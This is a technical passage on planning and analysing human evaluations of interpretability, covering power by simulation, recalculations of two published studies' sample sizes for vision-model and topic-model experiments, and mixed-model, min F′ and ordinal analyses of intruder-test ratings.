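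Formulas of this kind can be accurate when the data meet their assumptions. *Precise Asymptotics for Linear Mixed Models with Crossed Random Effects* (2024) derives a sample-size formula for a design with two crossed random factors and checks it on simulated data. The target was 90% power, and the simulated studies achieved between 88% and 90%. The data were simulated from the model the formula assumes, so this result supports the mathematics but doesn't show how well the model fits real ratings.

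### Power by simulation

A power formula applies only to the design it was derived for. Real studies lose raters, have uneven numbers of trials and often use an analysis that has no formula. Simulation handles all of these, and *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card and colleagues) recommends it as the general method. The researcher generates many datasets with a known true difference, analyses each one as planned, and counts how often the result is significant in the right direction.

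For the illustrative study, one simulation would go through these steps.

1. Draw 350 true feature scores for each method, with means of 0.60 for A and 0.70 for B and a standard deviation of 0.25. A distribution limited to the range from 0 to 1, such as the beta distribution, avoids impossible scores.
2. Give each of the 42 raters a general skill and a leaning for each method. The leanings have a standard deviation of 0.05.
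3. Assign features to raters exactly as the study will, in 14 groups of three.
4. For each trial, combine the feature's score with the rater's skill and leaning to get the probability of a correct answer, and draw a right or wrong answer with that probability.
5. Remove data in the way the study expects to lose them, for instance by deleting some raters.
6. Run the planned analysis and record whether it finds a significant advantage for B.
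7. Repeat all of this 1,000 times. The share of significant results is the power.

More repetitions make the power estimate more precise. If the true power is 80%, the 95% margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points with 1,000 repetitions and 5.5 with 200. The team should also run the simulation with equal means for A and B. If the analysis then shows a difference in much more than 5% of the datasets, it leaves out a source of variation, and its power estimate can't be trusted.

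Card and colleagues list seven parameters for simulating human ratings of two systems: the average rating, the difference between the systems, and five variances. The variances describe how much raters differ in strictness, how much they differ in their preference for a system, how much items differ in quality, how much an item's quality depends on the system, and the remaining noise. The two item variances merge when comparing methods that extract features. Each feature belongs to only one method, so its general quality is the same as its quality under that method, and $\sigma_F$ covers both. A right-or-wrong test also needs no value for the noise, because the random draw in step 4 produces it.

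Card and colleagues took their low-variance and high-variance settings from mixed models, which jointly estimate the average difference between systems and the variances of the random factors. They simulated 200 experiments for each combination of variances, sample sizes and true difference.

They then compared the results with what researchers do in practice. They collected 117 experiments from 41 papers presented at EMNLP 2019, a large conference on language processing. Each experiment compared a new model with the best baseline. In 69% of the experiments, raters judged 100 items or fewer, and in 57% each item received three ratings. Three was also the most common number of raters. Over a third of the experiments didn't report how many ratings each item received, and 28% didn't report the total number of raters. Of all the human evaluations they examined from the conference, including other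 types of judgement, only 24% reported a significance test.

With the high-variance values, which were typical of most of the datasets, three raters and 100 items were too few to reliably detect a difference smaller than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Even with the low-variance values, detecting a difference of 0.05 required ten or more ratings per item.

The variance formula leads to almost the same answer and makes the cause visible. In the high-variance setting, raters' preferences for a system have a standard deviation of 0.11, differences between items in the effect of the system have one of 0.14, and single ratings have one of 0.26. If the first two figures describe gaps between the systems, and three raters judge 100 items from both systems, the variance of the observed difference is

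$$\frac{0.11^2}{3} + \frac{0.14^2}{100} + \frac{2 \times 0.26^2}{300} \approx 0.0047$$

The minimum detectable difference is then $2.80 \times \sqrt{0.0047} \approx 0.19$. Raters account for 86% of the variance, so even an unlimited number of items would lower this only to 0.18. The study therefore needs more raters, unlike the five-block design, which had 75 raters and needed more features.

Several recent studies with human judges have used simulations. *Cross-cultural evaluation of taste-sound correspondences in AI-generated music* (2026) used one because no ready formula fitted its design, in which each listener rated 12 descriptors for three of four musical prompts. The researchers took an effect from an earlier sample of 90 Italians, scaled it to small, medium and large versions, and simulated 250 datasets for each sample size from 20 to 150. Detecting the medium effect required about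 80 participants per country. The simulation varied only the number of participants, so its result applies to new listeners and can't be used to work out how many prompts a study would need to generalise to other music.

*Roleplay-doh* (2024), a study of simulated patients that counsellors create with a language model, reached 80% power with only five judges in its simulation. The researchers treated the judges as a random factor but the counsellors as fixed, so their calculation leaves out the variation that would come from recruiting other counsellors. Treating features as fixed in a comparison of autoencoders would reduce the calculated sample size in the same way.

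### Software

The web application by Judd and colleagues calculates power for all the designs in their review. It accepts either a raw difference with raw variances or a standardised effect size with each variance as a share of the total. The raw inputs avoid the ambiguity of $d$ and match the form of the assumptions in the illustrative study.

Many researchers run simulations with packages for the statistical language R. The simr package starts from a mixed model fitted to existing data, generates new datasets from it and reports how often the effect is significant. Brysbaert and Stevens used it for their reaction-time data, and both *Roleplay-doh* and *Generative AI as a Safety Net for Survey Question Refinement* used it to choose their sample sizes. The survey study's analysis plan included ordinary mixed models and logistic ones, which suit yes-or-no outcomes, but the simulation covered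 only the logistic models because they need larger samples. Intruder trials also have right-or-wrong outcomes, so a team that plans to analyze them with a logistic model should use that model in its simulation.

A simulation based on pilot data also uses the pilot's estimate of the difference between methods. Steen and Markert used the differences they observed between summarisers in their simulations, and they say the results probably overestimate power and are useful only for comparing designs. The team should keep the variances from the fitted model but replace the observed difference with its chosen $\delta$.

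Without a pilot, the team can simulate the data from scratch. *Power Analyses* (Schad, Rabe and Kliegl, 2021) shows how to do this in R, using designr to set which participant sees which item and simLMM to generate the responses. One example has every participant see both conditions while each item belongs to only one, as in a comparison of feature-extraction methods. The paper also mentions faux, another package for simulating data.

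Mixed models sometimes fail to reach a stable solution, and the team can use a simulation to check for this before paying any raters. In one of Schad and colleagues' examples, half of the fitted models produced a warning. If more than 1% of the fits have problems, they suggest adding participants or items, or simplifying the model, though they call this threshold a rule of thumb without evidence behind it. To reduce such failures, they leave out the correlations between random effects. They keep the terms that let the difference between conditions vary from person to person (the raters' leanings in the illustrative study), because dropping those can greatly increase the number of false positives.

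## Checking two published power calculations

A reader can also use the formulas for planning a study to check someone else's plan, by recalculating the sample size from the stated assumptions and then comparing those assumptions with the study that followed. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel's study of vision models and Hoyle and colleagues' study of topic models both describe their planning in enough detail for this.

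### The plan for nine vision models

Zimmermann and colleagues wanted to know whether larger and newer vision models have more interpretable features. In their pilot, the first authors and other lab members judged features from two models, GoogLeNet and a version of ResNet-50 trained to withstand manipulated images. Accuracy on the two-choice test differed by 0.10 between the models, with a standard deviation of 0.15, so Cohen's $d$ was 0.67. The team based its planning value on both the pilot and its judgment that a difference of 10 percentage points would matter in practice.

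For the main study, the team planned to use the Mann-Whitney test, which compares the ranks of the feature scores. A t-test assumes roughly normal scores, and accuracies that mostly lie between 50% and 100% are unlikely to be normal. The target was 95% power at a significance level of 1%, to allow for up to five tests. These stricter goals replace the usual multipliers of 1.96 and 0.84 with 2.58 and 1.64, so a t-test needs about

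$$\frac{2 \times (2.58 + 1.64)^2}{(0.10/0.15)^2} \approx 80$$

features per model. Estimating the standard deviation from the sample adds about two. With normal data, the Mann-Whitney test is 95.5% as efficient as the t-test, and $82/0.955$ is 86, the number in the paper.

The match also implies that the 1% level must already include the correction for five tests, since dividing it by five again would have required about 108 features. The calculation also seems to assume normal scores, even though the team chose the test because they did not expect normality. This assumption makes little difference, because even for the least favourable distribution the test is 86.4% as efficient as the t-test, and the requirement would be 95 features.

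The team wanted each feature's score to have a standard error of about 0.1. For $T$ independent responses, the standard error $\sqrt{p(1-p)/T}$ is largest at a true accuracy of $p = 0.5$, where 25 responses are enough. The team chose 30, which gives 0.091 at 50% accuracy and 0.073 at 80%. The responses weren't fully independent, because each feature had ten sets of images with three responses to each. If differences between the image sets accounted for a third of the variance in responses, the standard error at 80% accuracy would be 0.094, still within the target.

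Each participant could do 40 real trials, so 86 features with 30 responses each would have required 64.5 participants per model. The team reduced the number of features to 84, which gives exactly 63.

The standard deviation of 0.15 is the hardest number to check, because it came from a small group of experts and the paper does not say how many trials each feature received in the pilot. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) offers indirect evidence. It develops an automated score, compares it with the human data from 2023, and estimates that noise in 30 responses limits the achievable correlation to 0.82. At a mean accuracy of 80%, this implies that observed feature scores have a standard deviation of about 0.12 if the ceiling refers to a correlation with true scores, or 0.16 if it refers to a correlation between two sets of noisy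 scores. The pilot's value was therefore a reasonable guess.

### How the study differed from its plan

In the pilot, everyone judged both models, so differences in general skill cancelled out. In the main study, each model had its own 63 participants. With 84 features per model, the standard error of a difference between two models is

$$0.15 \times \sqrt{\frac{2}{84}} \approx 0.023$$

or 2.3 points. If people's general accuracy varies with a standard deviation of 10 points, as assumed earlier for separate raters, this rises to 2.9 points.

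The team also ran 36 tests instead of the planned five, because it compared every pair of the nine models. Dividing 5% by 36 gives a significance level of 0.14% per test. The table shows how both changes affect the power to detect a 10-point difference with 84 features per model.

| Number of tests | Standard deviation of raters' general skill | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 95% |
| 36 | 0 | 85% |
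| 5 | 10 points | 79% |
| 36 | 10 points | 57% |

Because the power target was high, power stays above the usual 80% even with 36 tests if raters don't differ, and about 113 features per model would have restored it to 95%. Differences between raters could be a bigger problem. The last two rows also assume an analysis that includes these differences in the standard error. A Mann-Whitney test on feature scores leaves them out, so at a nominal level of 1% it would give a false positive about 4% of the time when the models are equally interpretable.

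The team could have avoided the problem without collecting more responses by having each participant judge four or five features from each of the nine models. Differences in participants' general skill would then have cancelled out, as they did in the pilot.

### Thirty responses per feature

Thirty responses per feature are more than the cost argument supports for a comparison of models. Suppose the standard deviation of 0.15 describes scores based on 30 responses, with a mean accuracy of 80%. Then $\sigma_F$ is 0.13, $\sigma_W^2$ is 0.14, and the ratio $\sigma_W^2/\sigma_F^2$ is about 8. Thirty responses would be the best number only if preparing a feature cost about 110 times as much as one response.

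The published costs are far from that. The experiments cost about $12,000 in payments and fees and produced 76,000 accepted responses, or 16 cents each. Finding natural reference images takes only one pass over the training images for each model, so an additional feature costs almost nothing. Some conditions instead used synthetic images, which a program optimises to activate the feature. These took about three hours per feature on a graphics card, and the electricity for about 700 features cost about $300, or 43 cents per feature. That is the price of about three responses, which makes the best number of responses per feature about five. If hardware and staff time made a feature ten times as expensive, the best number would be about 15.

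With five responses per feature, the same 2,520 responses would have covered 504 features per model. If raters' skill didn't vary, the study could then have detected a difference of about 6 points instead of 10, at the same significance level and power.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) tested this trade-off directly in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, with a pilot of 80 features and ten trials per feature. They found that getting a stable model score depended more on the number of features than on the number of repetitions. Their main experiment ran 1,677 trials per model on between 500 and 1,300 different features, or one to four trials per feature on average.

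However, Zimmermann and colleagues also wanted reliable scores for single features, so that others could use the data to develop automated measures. Thirty responses per feature are defensible for that purpose. The 2024 score reached a correlation of 0.80 with the human scores, close to the ceiling of 0.82. With five responses per feature, noise would have lowered the ceiling to about 0.5 or less, making it much harder to tell a good automated measure from a mediocre one.

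### What the vision results exclude

The 76,000 accepted responses cover several models, two kinds of reference images and several levels of difficulty. One model in one condition has only 2,520 responses, covering 84 features. The precision of a comparison depends mostly on the number of features.

With natural reference images, all nine models scored about 80%, and most of the 36 differences were not significant. The 95% confidence interval for a difference between two models is the observed difference plus or minus about 4.5 points, or 5.7 points if raters' skill varies as assumed above. ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32, a model with a different architecture, scored 80%. The wider interval for this difference runs from about −3 to 9 points, which excludes the 10 points that the team considered relevant. The same is true for any two models whose observed scores differ by no more than about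 4 points. The non-significant results are therefore informative, although the study could easily have missed a true difference of 5 points.

The conclusion is weaker for synthetic reference images. The manipulation-resistant ResNet-50 scored significantly higher than every other model tested with these images except GoogLeNet. With a standard deviation of 0.15 and a correction for all pairs, a difference has to be at least roughly 6 or 7 points to be significant. The confidence intervals for these differences must therefore extend beyond 10 points, so the results for synthetic images don't rule out differences of practical importance.

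On the project's web page, Zimmermann and colleagues write that GoogLeNet is still more interpretable than eight state-of-the-art models. Most of the individual comparisons with GoogLeNet don't support this. If all nine models were equally interpretable, GoogLeNet would still come first one time in nine. The 2024 paper provides better evidence, since the automated score ranked GoogLeNet first among 835 models. The average scores of those models ranged only from 0.80 to 0.91, so most pairs differed by much less than 10 points.

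The claim that scale does not improve interpretability is broader than a claim about nine specific models. Only a few pairs of models in the study isolate the effect of scale, such as two versions of ResNet-50, one trained on about one million images and the other on about 400 million. Rating more features wouldn't add more such pairs.

A power calculation also assumes that the test measures the same thing in every model, which Colin and colleagues found a reason to doubt. They repeated the two-choice test but replaced the strongly activating reference images with images from the middle of the feature's activation range, which reveal little about what activates it. People should then have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% on ResNet-50 and 53.6% on ViT-B/32, presumably because they could still use the weakly activating images to rule out one answer.

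Measured from these baselines, ViT-B/32 is ahead, with a gain of about 27 points compared with 23 for ResNet-50. Colin and colleagues conclude that the ranking reverses. But the standard error of this 4-point difference is almost 3 points if the four scores are independent, so the new order is not established either. It also depends on the correction. If people either recognise the feature or fall back on the baseline, the share of trials with recognition is

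$$\frac{0.83 - 0.60}{1 - 0.60} \approx 0.58 \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{0.80 - 0.536}{1 - 0.536} \approx 0.57$$

for ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32, which is practically a tie. A larger sample would not have removed this bias. The automated score from 2024 may have it too, because the program solves the same two-choice task with the same kinds of reference images.

### The simulated plan for topic models

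Hoyle and colleagues had people judge topics from one classical model and two neural ones, with 50 topics per model. They used simulation to plan the number of annotators. The simulation for the intruder test worked as follows.

1. Label each of model A's 50 topics as coherent or incoherent, with equal probability.
2. Give model B four fewer coherent topics than A.
3. Let each annotator find the intruder with a probability of 0.85 in a coherent topic and 1/6, the guessing rate, in an incoherent one.
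4. Add up the correct answers for each model and run a one-tailed test of whether A's share is higher.
5. Repeat this many times and count how often the test is significant.

The value of 0.85 is a rough estimate from Chang and colleagues' data. The simulation for the three-point rating task has the same structure, but each topic has a true rating of 1, 2 or 3. If the true rating is 1 or 3, annotators give that rating three quarters of the time and a 2 the rest of the time. If it is 2, they rate the topic correctly half of the time. The team chose these probabilities so that agreement between simulated annotators would resemble that in an earlier study. Model B has four fewer topics with a true rating of 3 than model A and four more with a true rating of 1.

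The target was 90% power at the 5% significance level. According to the appendix, this required 15 annotators per topic for the ratings and 25 for the intruder test, but the main text gives a minimum of 15 for both tasks.

A normal approximation reproduces these results fairly well. Four topics out of 50 are 8% of the topics, and each one changes the expected accuracy by $0.85 - 0.167 = 0.683$. The difference in accuracy between the models is therefore

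$$0.08 \times 0.683 \approx 0.055$$

or 5.5 points. The approximation gives 23 annotators for the intruder test and 12 for the ratings. Both published numbers are the next multiple of five, so the team may have tried only sample sizes in steps of five.

With 15 annotators, the intruder test would have had only about 74% power, so it matters how many the team used. The paper lists scores for eight topics. After rounding, all eight intruder scores are multiples of 1/26, and four of them (0.23, 0.65, 0.77 and 0.96) are not multiples of 1/15. The average ratings are all multiples of 1/15. The study therefore seems to have followed the appendix, with one more annotator than needed in the intruder test.

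The simulation gives every annotator the same ability. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, which Hoyle and colleagues cite for their planning, Card and colleagues warn that treating all workers as identical may overestimate power. The overestimate is probably small here. Each person saw about a quarter of the topics, so roughly 100 people must have taken the intruder test for each document collection. If people varied in how much they leaned towards a model, with a standard deviation of 5 points, power with 26 answers per topic would fall only from about 94% to 92%.

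### What people found and what the automated metric found

The study's automated metric was NPMI (normalised pointwise mutual information), which measures how much more often a topic's words occur within ten words of each other in a large reference collection than they would by chance. The neural model D-VAE had clearly the highest NPMI on both document collections, Wikipedia and the New York Times, and the classical model came second.

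The human scores were much closer together. Average accuracy on the intruder test was between 0.7 and 0.8, and average ratings were between 2.5 and 2.8 out of 3. Different models also did best on the two tasks, so the human scores did not confirm the clear winner.

The human comparison had enough power for the topics it tested. The team compared NPMI between models with a t-test on 50 topic scores per model, which counts differences between topics as error. For the intruder test, it compared the proportion of correct answers between models, and with about 1,300 answers per model, a difference of only about 3 percentage points would be significant. NPMI produced a clear winner even though its test was the stricter of the two, which strengthens the evidence that NPMI exaggerates differences between models.

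Hoyle and colleagues also measured how often the metric shows a difference that human raters don't see. They repeatedly drew two separate sets of 50 topics from all 150 and treated them as the output of two models. There was no meaningful difference in the human scores for 31% to 48% of the significant differences in NPMI, depending on the task, the document collection and the reference collection. The lowest rate for any automated metric was 19%.

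These percentages depend on how large a difference counts as meaningful. The team set the limit at 5 points of accuracy in the intruder test and 0.11 points on the rating scale, and described both as equivalent to roughly 2.5 incoherent topics. Under the assumptions of the team's simulation, however, both limits correspond to about 3.7 topics out of 50. A true difference of three coherent topics would therefore count as no difference, so some of the metric's apparent errors may reflect small real differences.

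### Why the plan holds only for those topics

In the simulation, model B always has four fewer coherent topics than model A, and only the annotators' answers vary between repetitions of a comparison. This is suitable for comparing two trained models when all 50 topics in each are evaluated, but not for a claim about the methods, because the topics are then only a sample.

The next table compares the two situations for the intruder test. It shows the power of a one-tailed test to detect a difference of 8 percentage points in the share of coherent topics, assuming, as in the simulation, that about half of the topics are coherent. When the topics are a random sample, the test's standard error includes the variation between them.

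| Annotators per topic | Power if the 50 topics are fixed | Power if they are a random sample |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 45% | 19% |
| 15 | 74% | 19% |
| 25 | 93% | 19% |
| 100 | over 99% | 20% |

Hoyle and colleagues call the study by Chang and colleagues underpowered because it had eight annotators per topic. Increasing that number to 25 doubles the power for a fixed set of topics but hardly changes the power for a claim about methods.

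The human scores suggest that more than half of the topics were coherent. Suppose the share is about 70%. Even if annotators could label every topic without error, the difference between two samples of 50 topics would have a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.7 \times 0.3}{50}} \approx 0.092$$

or 9.2 points, which is more than the 8 points the study was meant to detect. For 90% power in a two-tailed test, the required number of topics per model is

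$$\frac{(1.96 + 1.28)^2 \times 2 \times 0.7 \times 0.3}{0.08^2} \approx 690$$

A one-tailed test like the one in the simulation would require about 560. Noise in 25 annotators' answers would add only about 5% to either number.

The published test would also be misleading if used for a claim about methods. With 70% coherent topics, 50 topics per model and 26 annotators, its computed standard error is less than a third of the actual one. Hoyle and colleagues ran a one-tailed test in each direction for every pair of models. If two methods were equally good, one of the two tests would be significant about 63% of the time.

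A model with 50 topics can't supply 690, so a team would have to train each method about 14 times and have people rate all the topics. Even then, the calculation assumes that topics from the same run are no more alike in coherence than topics from different runs. The team would also have to repeat the selection of settings. Hoyle and colleagues tried 164 combinations of settings for each method and, for the human study, chose the one with the highest NPMI. Their results therefore concern models chosen to do well on this automated metric, and a different selection rule might have produced topics that people found easier or harder to understand.

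## Analysing the ratings

Suppose the team carries out its plan with 42 raters in 14 groups and 350 features per method, and raters find the intruder 7 percentage points more often for B than for A. The analysis has to put an interval around this difference that accounts for how much it could change with a different sample of features and raters.

### Averages per feature and per group

The simplest valid analysis gives each feature one score, its average over three trials, and compares the 350 scores for A with the 350 for B in a t-test. Under the central assumptions, the standard error is

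$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{350}\left(0.0625 + \frac{0.165}{3}\right)} \approx 0.026$$

and the 95% interval for B's advantage runs from 1.9 to 12.1 points. This interval allows for other features but treats the 42 raters as the only ones of interest. With raters' leanings included, the standard error is 2.8 points. The omission does little harm here, since equal methods would look significantly different in about 7% of studies instead of 5%. If only five raters had shared the trials for 858 features per method, the rate would be 36%.

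Steen and Markert suggest averaging the judgements within independent blocks, which takes raters into account without a complicated model. Each of the 14 groups has its own raters and features, so the team can subtract A's average from B's in each group and run a t-test on the 14 differences. Chance differences in features, raters' leanings and trial noise all make these numbers vary, so their spread gives the correct standard error of 2.8 points. With only 14 numbers, the multiplier is 2.16 instead of 1.96, and the interval runs from 0.9 to 13.1 points. Power to detect a true 10-point difference falls from about 94% to 91%.

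A randomisation test on the same 14 differences doesn't require them to be normally distributed. It flips their signs in every combination and counts how often the average is at least as far from zero as the observed one. In Steen and Markert's simulations, a randomisation test on block averages had as much power as a full statistical model when there were enough blocks. Five blocks are too few, because they allow only 32 combinations of signs and the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32, or 0.06. The earlier design with 75 raters in five blocks could not reach significance in this test.

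### Combining two tests with min F′

If every rater judges every feature, the data contain no independent groups. Clark's min F′ was designed for this case. For two methods, an F value is the square of the observed difference divided by its standard error. $F_1$ takes the standard error from the variation between raters and $F_2$ takes it from the variation between features. The combined statistic and its degrees of freedom are

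$$\min F' = \frac{F_1 F_2}{F_1 + F_2}, \qquad df = \frac{(F_1 + F_2)^2}{F_1^2/n_2 + F_2^2/n_1}$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the error degrees of freedom of the two separate tests.

Suppose ten raters each do one trial per feature on all 100 features from each autoencoder, and the observed difference is 9 points. The central assumptions then give these results.

| Test | Standard error (points) | F | Degrees of freedom | p |
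|---|---|---|---|---|
| against raters | 2.9 | 9.76 | 1 and 9 | 0.01 |
| against features | 4.0 | 5.13 | 1 and 198 | 0.02 |
| min F′ | 4.9 | 3.36 | 1 and 65 | 0.07 |

Both separate tests are significant, but the combined test is not. In *Avoiding the language-as-a-fixed-effect fallacy*, Hutchinson, Wei and Louwerse stress that min F′ can be non-significant even when both F values are significant. The formula adds the two squared standard errors, so min F′ is always smaller than either F value.

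Trial noise is part of both standard errors, so min F′ counts it twice. The variance formula used for planning counts it once and gives 4.6 points instead of 4.9. Counting it twice usually makes the test only slightly more conservative. Forster and Dickinson found that min F′, which is a lower bound for F′, tends to be very close to it. Schuurman recommends min F′ when researchers can't match or counterbalance their items, and they can't counterbalance features between two extraction methods.

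### The mixed model for two autoencoders

A mixed model does the same job in one step and can handle missing answers and uneven numbers of trials. Let $x_i$ be $-\tfrac12$ if feature $i$ comes from A and $+\tfrac12$ if it comes from B. The answer of rater $r$ on feature $i$ is then

$$y_{ri} = \beta_0 + \beta x_i + u_r + v_r x_i + w_i + e_{ri}$$

Here $\beta$ is B's average advantage. The term $u_r$ is rater $r$'s general skill, and $v_r$ is how much B's advantage for that rater exceeds $\beta$. The term $w_i$ is how much easier feature $i$ is than the average feature of its method, and $e_{ri}$ is trial noise. Statisticians call $u_r$ and $w_i$ random intercepts and $v_r$ a random slope. The model treats all three as draws from normal distributions and estimates their variances.

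In the notation of lme4, a widely used R package, the model is

`score ~ x + (1 + x | rater) + (1 | feature)`

Each bracket lists what varies, then the units it varies across. Feature labels must be unique across methods. If the first feature of method A and the first feature of method B are both labelled "1", the program treats them as one feature judged under both methods, and the standard error is too small.

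A slope for features would describe how much more coherent a particular feature is under B than under A. The formula omits it because each feature exists under only one method. Barr and colleagues make the same point about words that belong to only one word class. No amount of data could determine the variance of such a slope, because infinitely many values would fit equally well. If a study compares the same features with and without highlights, each feature has a score in both conditions, and the model needs a slope for features.

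If raters see the same feature more than once, the analyst should add `(1 | rater:feature)` to the model. If each method has several training runs, adding `(1 | run)` accounts for the differences between runs.

The standard output of lme4 includes a t value but no p-value. The Psychonomic Society's *Putting p’s into lmer* summarises simulations by Steven Luke (2016), who compared several ways of calculating one. Treating t as if it were normally distributed inflated the false-positive rate somewhat. The Satterthwaite and Kenward-Roger approximations, which estimate the degrees of freedom, did best, and they matter most with small panels. The R packages lmerTest and afex provide both.

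Hutchinson and colleagues simulated 3,400 datasets with effects ranging from none to strong. Mixed models found a significant effect in 52.5% of them and min F′ in 29.3%. This gap overstates the gain in power, because the mixed models' p-values came from a sampling method that is too lenient. In Barr and colleagues' simulations with 24 items, that method gave 19% false positives even when the model included slopes for participants.

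### Right-or-wrong answers and rating scales

An intruder trial is either right or wrong, and the linear model above can predict impossible accuracies such as 105%. For a balanced comparison of two averages this hardly matters, and the result is in percentage points. A logistic model avoids impossible predictions by working with log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of a correct answer:

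$$\log\frac{p_{ri}}{1 - p_{ri}} = \beta_0 + \beta x_i + u_r + v_r x_i + w_i$$

Its $\beta$ is harder to interpret because it describes features of average difficulty, not the average over all features. Suppose the true mean accuracies are 60% and 70%, and features vary as much as in the illustrative study. Converting the two fixed estimates directly into probabilities gives a difference of almost 13 points instead of 10. To get the correct difference, the analyst has to average the predicted probabilities over the estimated distribution of features.

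Guessing also causes a problem for the logistic model, because its curve falls towards zero while accuracy on an unreadable feature stays at chance, which is 20% or 50%. The table shows how much the log-odds change when raters recognise the answer in an extra tenth of the trials and guess in the rest.

| Share of trials with recognition | No guessing | Five options | Two options |
|---|---|---|---|
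| from 10% to 20% | 0.81 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| from 80% to 90% | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.75 |

In a logistic model of a two-choice test, the same gain in recognition counts almost four times as much for easy features as for hard ones, so the model undervalues a method that mainly improves the least readable features. In percentage points, the gain is the same in both rows.

The analyst could build guessing into the model by setting

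$$p_{ri} = g + (1 - g)\,\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\eta_{ri}}}$$

where $g$ is the guessing rate and $\eta_{ri}$ is the right-hand side of the logistic model. But this model can't represent features on which people do worse than chance, such as the topic in Chang and colleagues' study where nearly everyone chose "taxis". It would treat that result as bad luck.

For a comparison of two means, the difference in plain accuracy is the safer main result, with a logistic model as a check. Converting accuracy into recognition, by subtracting $g$ and dividing by $1 - g$, doesn't change the test result. With five options, a 10-point difference becomes 12.5 points, and its standard error grows by the same factor. This holds only if both methods have the same baseline, and Colin and colleagues found that this was not true of the vision models they tested.

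Direct ratings such as No, Maybe and Yes call for an ordinal model. The one that Steen and Markert used for their seven-point ratings is, in this notation,

$$\log\frac{P(y_{ri} \le c)}{P(y_{ri} > c)} = \mu_c - (\beta x_i + u_r + v_r x_i + w_i)$$

The thresholds $\mu_c$ mark the boundaries between neighbouring answers, and the model estimates them from the data. The step from No to Maybe can therefore be larger or smaller than the step from Maybe to Yes. All raters share the same thresholds, so the model fits poorly if some raters use Maybe for almost everything and others never use it. Steen and Markert fitted the model with the R package ordinal.

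### How many random effects to include

Psycholinguists disagree about whether a model should contain every random effect that the design allows. Barr and colleagues say it should, at least when the researcher is testing a hypothesis chosen in advance. They simulated experiments with 24 participants and 12 or 24 items, and analysed 100,000 datasets for each combination of settings. The table shows their results for items that belong to only one condition, as features do. The last column gives power after a downward adjustment for methods with too many false positives, which makes the comparison fair.

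| Analysis | False positives, 12 items | False positives, 24 items | Power, 24 items | Corrected power, 24 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| test against participants only | 42% | 34% | 71% | 21% |
| mixed model with intercepts only | 10% | 11% | 45% | 31% |
| both separate tests significant | 6% | 8% | 40% | 34% |
| full mixed model | 7% | 6% | 36% | 34% |
| min F′ | 4% | 5% | 33% | 33% |

The intercepts-only model leaves out participants' leanings towards a condition. Its apparent higher power disappears after the correction. When items appeared in both conditions, the model gave false positives in about half of the datasets.

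Barr and colleagues also object to using tests to choose the random effects. A study designed to detect an average difference may have little power to detect variation between people, so testing can lead researchers to drop a term that belongs in the model.

Bates, Kliegl and colleagues (2015), in *Parsimonious Mixed Models*, reply that the data often cannot support a full model. They reanalysed an experiment with three two-level factors, 56 participants and 32 items, for which the full model has 73 variance and correlation parameters. They started with that model and removed what the data did not support, which left the two intercepts, one slope for items and one correlation. Their reanalyses of experiments that Barr and colleagues had discussed did not change any conclusions about the average effects. They also consider the simulations unrealistic, because the simulated effect was unusually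 large and the correlations between random effects ranged from −0.8 to 0.8.

Unnecessary terms in a mixed model can reduce power, as Matuschek, Kliegl and colleagues (2015) show in *Balancing Type I Error and Power in Linear Mixed Models*. They simulated 50 participants who responded to 20 items in both conditions, with no variation in the effect between participants or items. The full model had 36% power and the model with intercepts only had 46%. They recommend starting from the full model and removing terms until the fit becomes significantly worse, using a lenient significance level of 0.2.

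Most of this dispute does not apply to a comparison of two autoencoders. Features have no slope, so the full model has only five variance and correlation parameters, including trial noise. The nearest equivalent in Matuschek and colleagues' simulation, a model with slopes for participants but not for items, had 43% power. The unnecessary slope therefore reduced power by about 3 percentage points, not 9.

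Testing whether to keep the raters' slope would also be unreliable. If $\sigma_{RM}$ is 0.05, a test at the 0.2 level would keep the slope in only about half of studies with 42 raters in 14 groups. Baayen and colleagues constructed a tiny teaching dataset in which three participants differed in their response to a condition, but the test (p = 0.23) favoured the model without those differences. The team should decide to include the raters' slope before seeing the data.

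With more methods the number of parameters does become a problem. A model that gives each rater a separate leaning for each of nine methods, with all the correlations, has 45 parameters for raters alone. Baayen and colleagues show a simpler form, which for this study would be

`score ~ method + (1 | rater) + (1 | rater:method) + (1 | feature)`

This version assumes that raters' leanings vary equally for all methods, and it needs only two rater variances, however many methods there are. Its `rater:method` variance is $\sigma_{RM}^2$ as defined for the sample-size formulas, so it is also convenient for two methods.

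### Failed fits

A program fits a mixed model by searching for the parameter values that make the data most probable. Sometimes the search does not converge, meaning it ends without settling on a solution. *Mixed Effects Models are Sometimes Terrible* (2017) lists common responses, including removing slopes at random and ignoring the convergence warning. Instead of these responses, the team can work through the following steps.

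1. Look for wrong labels and for raters with very few answers, since a handful of nearly empty records can prevent convergence.
2. Allow more iterations or try another search algorithm.
3. Remove the correlation between raters' skill and their leanings. In Barr and colleagues' simulations with 24 items, this left the false-positive rate at 6%.
4. Remove the raters' general skill but keep their leanings, which raised the rate to between 6% and 7%. Removing the leanings instead raised it to 11%.
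5. Fit a Bayesian version of the model, or go back to one difference per group.

Bates and colleagues regard failure to converge as a sign that the model is too complex for the data. *Mixed Effects Models are Sometimes Terrible* finds no clear support for that link in the statistical literature. A perception experiment in *Confronting Quasi-Separation in Logistic Mixed Effects for Linguistic Data* (2016) is a counterexample. The logistic model converged in lme4 only after the researchers had removed every random effect except an intercept for participants. A Bayesian version converged with all the random effects and found evidence of variation in each. Barr and colleagues have the impression that right-or-wrong data cause more convergence failures than continuous data do. Intruder trials produce right-or-wrong data, so a failed fit is poor evidence that raters have no leanings.

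A model can also converge with a variance estimate of exactly zero. Under the central assumptions, this would happen to $\sigma_{RM}$ in about one in seven studies with the 42-rater design. The standard error then falls to roughly the value from the t-test on feature scores. It is prudent to recalculate the interval with $\sigma_{RM} = 0.05$ and report both versions.

### Three to five raters

No model can estimate the variation between raters well from three people. Even if all three raters do better on method B, the evidence is weak, because three independent raters would all favour the same method a quarter of the time if the methods were equal. Raters who judge the same features agree even more often.

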